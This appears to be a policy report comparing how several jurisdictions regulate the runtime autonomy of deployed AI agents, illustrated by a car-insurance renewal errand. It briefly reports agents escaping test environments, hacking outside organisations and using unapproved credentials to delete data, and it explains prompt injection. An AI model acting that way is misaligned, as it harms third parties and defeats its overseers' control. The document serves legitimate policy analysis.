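# How national regimes regulate the runtime autonomy of deployed AI agents

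## What does it mean to regulate an agent while it is running?

An AI agent uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process expense claims, and consumers are starting to hand them shopping and household paperwork. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves its reader to act on its answer, an agent sends messages, changes files or makes payments itself, often with no person deciding on each step. Governments can regulate this behaviour when a developer releases the model, when a company puts a product on the market, or when the agent acts. China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and South Korea combine these approaches differently, and much of what their authorities have written specifically about agents is advice rather than law.

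Official definitions of AI agents from Singapore, the UK and China all centre on the ability to act, but they differ somewhat in scope. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition and concentrates on agents that run on generative AI, which produces text or images. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four regulators, covers a wider range of software, including recommender systems, so long as the service takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), Chinese authorities define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

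The word "agent" can mislead lawyers, for whom an agent is someone with authority to bind another person. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is only a technological label under the common law of the UK, Australia and the United States. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility. Any duty must therefore fall on a person or an organisation: the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under their own name; the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use; or the user, a private individual who gives it tasks.

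### From model to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when engineers add software, called scaffolding, that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the model's role and limits. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service.

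These parts work in a loop. The model takes in the goal and its instructions, produces a plan, and writes a request to use a tool, for instance to search for insurance quotes. The scaffolding executes the request and feeds the result back as new text, which the model uses to work out the next step. Each action outside the model is a tool call. An agent uses what it finds to complete a task of several steps. The DRCF does not count a system as an agent merely because it can look things up, since many ordinary assistants search the web.

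Permissions determine what a tool call can affect. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that chooses its own method may be unable to damage anything because it works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while one that follows a rigid script may do serious harm with one mistake because it can overwrite a company's records.

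The same model can therefore be harmless in one setting and risky in another. A model that can only read a folder of old insurance documents can do no worse than write a bad summary. If it can also spend money, misreading a document can lead to a wrong purchase. Tools also make deliberate attacks more harmful. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions inside a web page or document, and the DRCF warns that a language model cannot always tell them from legitimate ones. A model without tools can do little worse than give a bad answer, but an agent with access to an inbox can leak the emails in it. Computer-use agents, which click, scroll and type as a person would, have the widest action-space. Nobody has to list their tools in advance, and IMDA points out that they can take any action a human can take with a computer and browser.

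Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, relays Google's account of a cybersecurity test in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, after it found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be within the scope of the exercise. In a closed network, the same behaviour would have affected only the test. Such tests are weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, but they do show that the consequences depend heavily on what a model is connected to. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, takes a similar view of products already on sale, such as mobile assistants. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), it attributes privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions to agents' high levels of autonomy and permissions.

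### Runtime autonomy, and a car insurance renewal

Runtime autonomy is what an agent in use may decide and do between one human decision and the next. Deployers and users set much of it after the developer has released the model. Without changing the model, they can loosen an instruction, add a tool, raise a spending limit or remove an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. Schemes that sort agents into autonomy tiers, by how much is left to the machine, must therefore allow for the possibility that one changed setting moves an agent to another tier.

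Requiring a person to approve every step would solve the problem, but it would remove most of the reason for using an agent. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Regulators must therefore decide which steps need a person and who is responsible for the rest.

An everyday errand is enough to raise these questions. The DRCF lists "renew this policy" among the household tasks that people might delegate. Suppose that a driver tells a phone assistant to renew a car insurance policy below a set price. The assistant then takes six steps:

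1. It reads the old policy.
2. It sends personal data to a comparison site.
3. It chooses an offer.
4. It accepts the insurer's terms.
5. It pays.
6. It cancels the old policy.

The driver makes one decision, at the start, and everything after it falls within the assistant's runtime autonomy unless someone has added a checkpoint.

The steps carry different risks. Reading the old policy changes nothing, but the driver cannot easily take back an address and a claims history once a comparison site has them. The price limit does not specify the cover, so the assistant may pick an offer with a large excess, the part of any claim that the driver pays. Commercial ties may also affect its choice, and the DRCF warns that ranking defaults and incentives can steer users towards a narrow set of options. Accepting the terms is meant to create a contract, although McCullagh argues that the software cannot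 itself assent to one. On payment, Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, describes a warning from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Cancellation leaves the driver uninsured if the new cover starts a day late, or if the payment fails after the old policy has ended. Even if every tool call works as its designers intended, the result could be one that the driver would have refused.

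Speed makes an agent harder to supervise. The DRCF calls it "bundling" when an agent pulls personal data from several sources, compares products, accepts terms, pays and passes data to third parties almost at once. A person doing these things by hand would decide on each separately, with time to read the terms or give up. With an agent, it may be unclear what the consumer has delegated and when the agent will involve them again.

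### Release, product and action duties

A release duty is an obligation on a model's developer, tied to making the model available. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks. In the insurance case, the duty falls on the company that trained the assistant's underlying model. That company may never learn that anyone is using the model to buy car insurance.

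A product duty applies when a system or device is placed on the market or changed afterwards. For example, a rule might require the phone maker to get the assistant tested and certified before selling it. China appears to be moving toward such duties in sensitive fields. *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), a secondhand summary on the blog AppSec Adventures, describes stricter filing, testing and certification in finance, healthcare, government and the judiciary.

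An action duty applies to what an agent does, regardless of who built it or what approvals it holds. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, expects businesses to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including pricing information and refund handling. If an agent's results break the rules, the business must correct its workflow promptly, as Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains.

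A duty's type depends on the event that triggers it, and the same subject can involve more than one type. In record-keeping, for example, a duty to build a logging function into the assistant before sale is a product duty, while a duty to keep and check the log of a particular purchase is an action duty.

Suppose the assistant buys a policy that excludes the driver's commute. The model may have passed every test before release because those tests covered other dangers. The assistant may also have done well in a certifier's trials and encountered an insurer's confusing website only in use. An action duty covers this particular purchase: whether the data transfer was lawful, whether the driver understood the delegation, and whether there is a right to a refund. Unless the duty requires monitoring or a checkpoint, however, it takes effect only after the money has been spent.

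Many action duties predate AI agents and come from technology-neutral rules, which apply to conduct or outcomes whatever the technology. All four DRCF members hold that agents fall within existing UK regimes, and their paper describes a retailer's customer assistant that could be subject to data protection, financial regulation, online safety, and competition and consumer law at the same time. China has similar overlaps. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), written before China had an agent-specific policy, notes that an agent already falls under Chinese law if it qualifies as a recommendation algorithm or a generative AI system.

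### Degrees of legal force

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and breaching it can bring penalties. The AI Act has this force, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents it as the first-ever legal framework on AI.

A licence condition binds only firms that need permission to do business, and a firm that breaches it can lose that permission. British financial regulation comes closest to applying such a condition to agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no requirements specific to AI, but the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum says that a firm could need FCA authorisation if its agent gives regulated financial advice or arranges deals. A phone assistant that arranges car insurance comes close to needing authorisation and may need it.

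A regulator's guidance on existing law explains how the regulator interprets rules that already apply. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the CMA published its guidance on agents on 9 March 2026. Ignoring that guidance does not in itself break the law, but the CMA can decide directly that a business has infringed consumer law and can fine it.

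A statutory code carries more weight, because legislation provides for it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is preparing one on AI and automated decision-making, and the law firm Ashurst expects that it could carry weight as evidence in enforcement. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on 8 October 2026 to shape the code. The ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of agents. Neely stresses that these are enquiries and that the ICO has not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

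Voluntary guidance carries no penalty of its own. Singapore's framework is the clearest example. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry's announcement, presents the framework as recommendations to organisations that deploy agents. IMDA has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies. A company that disregards the framework is still subject to existing Singapore law.

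An industry pact is a promise that companies make to one another, and its effect depends on contracts, reputation or a watchful regulator. Chinese authorities want industry self-discipline to operate alongside clear "red lines", according to a translation of their May 2026 policy published in the newsletter Sinocism. The UK has a looser arrangement in which developers make promises to a regulator. Neely notes that ten of the largest model developers have made, or committed to make, data protection changes, and that the ICO is monitoring whether they follow through.

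China's Implementation Opinions on AI agents do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Three government bodies issued them, and Xinhua describes them as guidelines. They are not a statute, but the agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so binding rules may come next in those areas. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* discusses them alongside the State Council's 2026 plan to speed up AI legislation. Companies operating in China have more reason to follow them than the word "guidelines" suggests.

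British regulators have become more definite over the year. The DRCF said in March that its paper should not be taken as current or future policy. By 30 October, its members were using *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) to set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The federal entry below does not cover the laws that US states have passed on model developers.

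The texts that deal most directly with agents tend to have the least legal force, while the statutes address AI in general.

| Jurisdiction and instrument | Date | Legal force, December 2026 | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Government policy guidelines | Mainly product |
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Voluntary guidance | Action (recommended) |
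| UK: CMA guidance on AI agents | 9 March 2026 | Guidance on binding consumer law | Action |
| UK: DRCF joint statement on personal AI agents | 30 October 2026 | Statement on existing law | Action |
| UK: ICO code on AI and automated decision-making | In preparation | None yet; statutory code once issued | Action |
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties applying in stages | Statute | Release and product |
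| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Statute | Mainly product |
| US (federal): Warner proposal on AI agents | June 2026 | None; proposal | Product and action |

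## Do duties at model release reach what an agent does later?

Duties at model release cover later use only where the law keeps a developer responsible after its model is out, and then mostly for very large harms. The EU goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them and to reassess the risks when the models' tools change. China requires some AI services to pass a security assessment and makes their operators deal with illegal content afterwards. US states require developers to publish safety plans, while the federal government has relied on early access to models and on one abrupt use of export controls. None of these duties would settle whether the phone assistant in the insurance example bought the right policy.

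### The EU's duties on models

The AI Act regulates a model separately from the system built on it. When a phone maker builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the phone maker is responsible for the agent, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties help the phone maker understand what it is buying, but they don't limit what the assistant may do.

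Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced capabilities. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *Recital 111* lists the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that such factors can be decisive. A model could therefore become subject to the heavier duties partly because it works well unattended. But the designation attaches to the model, so a company that raises its assistant's spending limit does not change the legal class of the underlying model.

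Most of the developers concerned meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

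The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that matters most for agents. Before release, a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
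- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Autonomy counts as a possible source of these risks. Developers consider whether the model can plan over long periods, operate a computer and evade oversight, as well as which tools it will have and how closely people will supervise it. Their tests must at least match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolding or tools, as far as developers know how customers plan to build on it or already use similar models. This is much more realistic than questioning the model without scaffolding or tools.

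The duties continue after release. Signatories monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. If they have good reason to think that their case for the model's safety has weakened, they must update their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The chapter's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools and a material change in how companies build the model into their systems. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed version. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

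In practice this has limited reach. The explicit duty to monitor a model inside an agent covers only agents that the model's developer provides or deploys. For other agents, the developer can use methods such as user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The procedure also covers only systemic risk. If the phone assistant buys an insurance policy that excludes the driver's commute, that is not a loss of control over an advanced model. Even if thousands of drivers had the same problem, a developer could plausibly conclude that the risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities and therefore not systemic.

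The Act does have rules for the agent as a system. It already bans harmful manipulation and requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. Stricter rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027. When a developer sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office enforces the bans and transparency duties. A national authority would normally enforce them for the phone maker's assistant. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

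### The first enforcement cases

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office starts with technical talks. If these are not enough, it can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn or recalled. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September.

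The best-known requests concern agents that gained access to outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the account in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

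Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. A duty tied to placing a model on the market does not clearly cover an accident in the developer's own test, although the Code commits signatories to managing risks during development. A check at release comes too late to prevent any damage a model does during testing.

The AI Office is also not equipped to follow individual deployments. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems a sensible use of a small staff, but someone else would have to oversee ordinary agents.

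### China's assessment and filing of services

China's main release duty applies to services offered to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), binding since 15 August 2023, cover organisations and individuals that use generative AI to provide the mainland public with text, images, audio, video or other content, including through a programming interface. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. This provider may be much closer to an agent's use than the company that trained the model.

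Providers also have duties while the service is running. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for instance by training the model further) and report it. If they find a user breaking the law with the service, they must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning, limiting functions or suspending the service to them. They must also keep the records and report the matter. Providers must run a complaints channel as well. Where other laws set no penalty, authorities can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

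These rules fit an agent's words better than its actions. In the insurance errand, they would clearly cover the assistant's written comparison of policies. They might also cover sending the driver's claims history to a comparison site, because providers must not illegally share what users enter. It is harder to argue that they cover payment and cancellation, because the measures define generative AI by the content it produces. A tool call arguably begins as generated text, but a duty to remove illegal content does little about a lawful purchase that the driver did not want. The measures do not apply to a company that uses an agent only internally, without offering a service to the mainland public.

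### US state laws on frontier developers

In the United States, states impose the binding release duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

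SB 53 takes account of autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. But the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that wiped a small company's records would fall far short of that.

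New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents.

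Annual audits should reflect actual use better than a single test, because an auditor can return after a developer has changed its models. But the auditor examines only the developer, while companies that these laws do not cover make most of the decisions about an agent's tools and permissions.

The state laws also face federal opposition. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a federal plan to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and possibly challenge them. The firm considered California and Colorado likely targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so developers still have to comply.

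### Federal access before release, and a sudden withdrawal

Federal policy concentrates on the weeks before a model's release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an earlier version allowed 90 days, and the signed order places the review outside the civilian standards office that had previously evaluated frontier models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, which is one of the gaps Conner identifies in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

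That same month, on 12 June, the Commerce Department also acted against models already in use. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

The legal basis was shaky. US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory fits a model's future outputs poorly, because they do not exist yet and the export control bureau has said that potential access to them does not count as an export. The models themselves did not fit an obvious control category either, since the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one. Transformer's *Washington made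 a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and post-hoc. Supporters of stronger regulation can object to the method and still agree that a government needs some way to stop an unsafe deployment.

Withdrawing a model is a very blunt way to control agents. It disables every agent that depends on the model, including assistants that were renewing insurance without trouble, and it cannot undo a purchase an agent has already made.

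No federal rule specific to AI agents limits what they may do while running, although general laws apply. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. Other lawmakers want developers to build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks.

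The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is working on agents more directly. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents to act securely on their users' behalf and work smoothly with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know which agent is requesting a payment and on whose authority.

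This work was still at an early stage in spring 2026. NIST took comments on securing agents until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity until 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A NIST standard would not bind companies by itself, but Pillsbury thinks such standards could influence what public bodies buy and what supervisors expect, which would give them some force without a new statute.

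### Why a test at release cannot settle later behaviour

Suppose that a developer tests its model in January with a web browser and a dummy payment tool, and finds nothing wrong. The phone assistant then takes shape in steps:

1. The phone maker connects the model to a real payment service and to customers' inboxes.
2. The phone maker instructs the assistant to finish errands without bothering the customer. In the January test, the model paused before paying; now it pays.
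3. The driver gives it permission to accept contract terms.
4. The assistant saves a note from an earlier errand that the driver likes the cheapest option. It later applies this to insurance, where the cheapest policy has a large excess.
5. A comparison site changes its pages, or an attacker plants a prompt injection in one of them.

Nobody has altered the model, so the January results may still describe it accurately, but they do not cover the assistant, which was built later.

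The developer cannot solve this by testing every possible assistant in advance. Twenty optional tools allow 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, and instructions and saved memories add further variations. Testing a sample helps but can miss rare failures. If 1,000 trial renewals produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million real renewals. Even this estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use, and each of the five steps makes that less likely.

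Nannini and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from EU law. Most agents share the same basic design, so their legal position depends on the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. An agent that ranks job applicants and one that searches patents may use the same model but raise very different legal questions. The paper therefore advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A model developer could not draw up that inventory before release because most of the entries would still be unknown.

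Release tests are still useful for finding out what a model can do. If a developer discovers that its model can break into well-defended networks, that matters for every agent built on the model, and a phone maker building one probably lacks the expertise to discover this itself.

### Safeguards that travel with the model

Developers can reply that they keep control after release. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and can limit access to vetted customers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every request for a tool call originates there, so the developer may be able to block a dangerous one. It can also give all its customers an improved safeguard at once. Better resistance to prompt injection, for example, would protect the insurance assistant and thousands of other agents without any work by the companies that deploy them.

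This is a good argument for keeping duties on developers, and the EU Code builds on it by requiring safeguards throughout a model's life. The argument is strongest for actions that are harmful in almost any setting, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and much weaker where the harm depends on facts the developer does not have. For example, a £600 payment looks the same whether or not the driver wanted the policy. Even with hacking, the harm can depend on context, because an authorised security tester and a criminal may send identical commands. In the Google test described earlier, a safeguard inside the model would have needed information about the limits of the exercise.

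Control also depends on how the developer distributes the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers then lose control. They can publish a safer version but cannot force anyone to install it, and users can retrain their own copies to remove the safeguards. Under the Code, signatories are to consider how they distribute the model and make safeguards robust against such retraining, but the Code cannot make a recall effective for copies already on other people's computers.

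Updates can also cause problems. A change that makes a model more cautious about payments might lead the assistant to cancel the old insurance policy and then stop before buying the new one. The developer may have checked the update for systemic risks and found none. Only the phone maker is likely to test whether insurance renewals still work, and none of these release duties requires it to.

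## How does China approve products that contain agents?

China has no general approval for agents, but it checks those that come preinstalled on phones. In November 2026 the industry ministry added these checks to the licence that a phone already needs before it goes on sale, and it now reviews later upgrades as well. The phone maker is responsible for some of what a release test misses, but only for preinstalled agents. For agents that run in the cloud, or that people install themselves, China relies mostly on policy guidelines, industry agreements and older rules for AI services.

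### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

The broadest Chinese text on agents is the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Much of the text is about promoting agents, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) shows. It calls for better models, shared technical standards and the use of agents in laboratories, factories, hospitals and courts, and security is one part among several. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the Opinions to a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

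"Opinions" are policy documents that rank below statutes, State Council regulations and formal ministry rules. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law they cannot create penalties, and under the Administrative Licensing Law they cannot create licences. To fine a company over its agent, an authority would therefore need to find a breach of some other law. Even so, a company that needs other approvals from these regulators has good reason to take them seriously.

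The measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 are separate from the Opinions and cover human-like AI services, which imitate a person and may form an emotional bond with the user. Some commentators mistakenly give this as the date the Opinions became enforceable. The two are easy to confuse because the Opinions also warn about addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly. The withdrawal of custom agents by Doubao and Qwen, the consumer assistants of ByteDance and Alibaba, also relates to the July measures. On services like these, a custom agent is typically an assistant that a user has set up with its own instructions and often a personality. Many such agents only chat, so their withdrawal is weak evidence of how China treats software that pays bills or deletes files.

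### Technical limits and traceable records

Item 7 of the Opinions is the most relevant to runtime autonomy. It calls for embedded rules and "behavioral guardrails" to keep agents within the law, and for records to verify and trace what an agent did in important settings. Item 6 complements it by sorting decisions by who may take them.

In the insurance errand, an embedded rule might be a spending cap in the scaffolding. If the driver's limit is £600, the software would reject a £640 payment whatever the model had written. This is more dependable than telling the model to stay below £600, since the model can misread an instruction or a prompt injection can override it. But a cap only works for limits that can be stated precisely, and no simple rule would catch a £550 policy that excludes the driver's commute.

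Item 7 suggests exploring blockchain for records, which makes it hard to alter earlier entries unnoticed. That would help if the phone maker and the insurer disagreed about whether the assistant had accepted certain terms, but it would not help the driver before the purchase. A tamper-resistant record can also be incomplete, for example if the agent takes a step that nobody logged as needing approval. The China Industrial Internet Research Institute included this danger in a list of ten agent risks published on 6 November. It describes an agent that finds and uses credentials with higher permissions without asking the user, leaves no approval record, and may go on to delete data. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article republished by Eastmoney, relays the warning but gives no figures on how often this happens.

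Item 7 uses the verbs "develop" and "explore". It does not specify what a record must contain, how long it must be kept or what test a guardrail must pass, so companies cannot check a product against it, though they can treat it as a sign of where requirements are heading.

The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) has commissioned 29 mandatory national standards, and the first one named covers basic security requirements for agent applications. The drafters must still consult on the text and put it through technical review. Companies in China may not sell products or provide services that fail to meet mandatory standards, so this one could make parts of item 7 enforceable. Its title refers to agent applications in general, not just to phones, so it could also cover agents that currently face no product check.

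### Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors

Item 11 grades agents by where people use them and what effects they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant sector regulator are to decide which uses are permissible. They can then require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies assessing themselves and reporting information, on platforms managing the agents they carry, and on industry self-discipline.

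The duty in item 11 falls mainly on regulators. The item does not specify what a hospital must file, or which test it must pass, to use an agent to help with diagnoses. The hospital has to check health and data rules, and whatever regulators decide next. Geopolitechs expects companies in such fields to need testing documents, third-party evaluations and traceable records before they can sell. This forecast is sensible, but the Opinions do not list these requirements. They support third-party testing services and the mutual recognition of results between testing bodies, without specifying when a company must buy testing.

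A general-purpose phone assistant is hard to place in this scheme because its uses carry different risks. Summarising a group chat looks low-risk, but buying car insurance is a financial transaction, which is close to one of the fields that China treats as sensitive. Regulators could classify the assistant by its riskiest use, which would put nearly every capable assistant in the strict group. They could instead require approval only for particular functions, such as buying financial products, but this suits a product with a fixed set of functions better than an agent that can open any website and work out what to do there.

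This approach reflects a view of risk that differs from the one common in American debates. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose compute quotas, credit ceilings, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. This is a reasonable point about ordinary products, since an assistant with a £600 limit cannot empty a bank account it has no access to. But somebody has to set these limits and keep them in place, and a user who gives an agent a full set of passwords has removed many of them.

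### Checks before a phone goes on sale

The industry ministry has a stronger tool, the network access licence, which China's Telecommunications Regulations require before a phone can be sold or connected to public networks. On 6 November 2026 the ministry published a notice that brings devices with preinstalled agents into this licensing process. The notice uses the Opinions' definition of an agent and covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar telecom terminals.

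The notice gets its force from a licence that already exists. Like the Opinions, it is a policy document, and the Administrative Licensing Law bars such documents from creating licences. A manufacturer whose phone fails the notice's tests risks being unable to sell it, whereas ignoring the Opinions may have no immediate consequence.

National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) sets out the main requirements. Licence testing must include a check, based on the relevant standards, that the agent and the device are compatible. The manufacturer must also have the device assessed for fraud risk and for its ability to counter fraud. Agents on the device should carry a unique identity code.

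Compatibility includes the use of permissions, communications functions, network and data security, users' rights and the execution of tasks, according to Zhou (2026) in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. A tester could therefore check whether an assistant reads messages without permission or continues a task after the user cancels it. The agent's developer must also publish a list of compatible models on the product's settings page, according to a Shanghai Securities News report republished by Eastmoney as *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026).

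The fraud tests address a danger that grows with an agent's permissions. Instead of talking a person through a bank transfer, a scammer might use prompt injection on the person's assistant to make it send the money. Testing before sale is worthwhile because the weakness could otherwise reach every buyer of the phone at once. But scammers change their methods after the test, and they can study the finished product.

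These checks come much closer to real use than a test of the model alone, because the ministry sees the agent on the actual device with the permissions the manufacturer has given it. But the tester cannot try every app and every request. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that reliability in open environments is among the hardest problems, because agents face many different app screens and vague instructions. Xiang wants independent security audits to become a mandatory national standard for these products, but the notice does not require them.

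### Changes after approval

Once it has the licence, the manufacturer must keep the device consistent with the version the ministry approved. It must report any major change to the ministry and have the device retested as required. These rules address one of the gaps that release duties leave.

Agents change mostly through software, so the notice has a separate procedure for upgrades to phones that people already own. It applies to upgrades sent over the air and by similar means. Take a phone maker that wants to let its assistant accept contract terms, which it could not do when the ministry licensed the phone:

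1. The phone maker submits an upgrade plan to the ministry. It states the timing, the number and type of users affected, and the safeguards.
2. It carries out the upgrade and submits a report on it.
3. The ministry organises an expert assessment and seeks comments.
4. The phone maker may then formally offer the new function to users.

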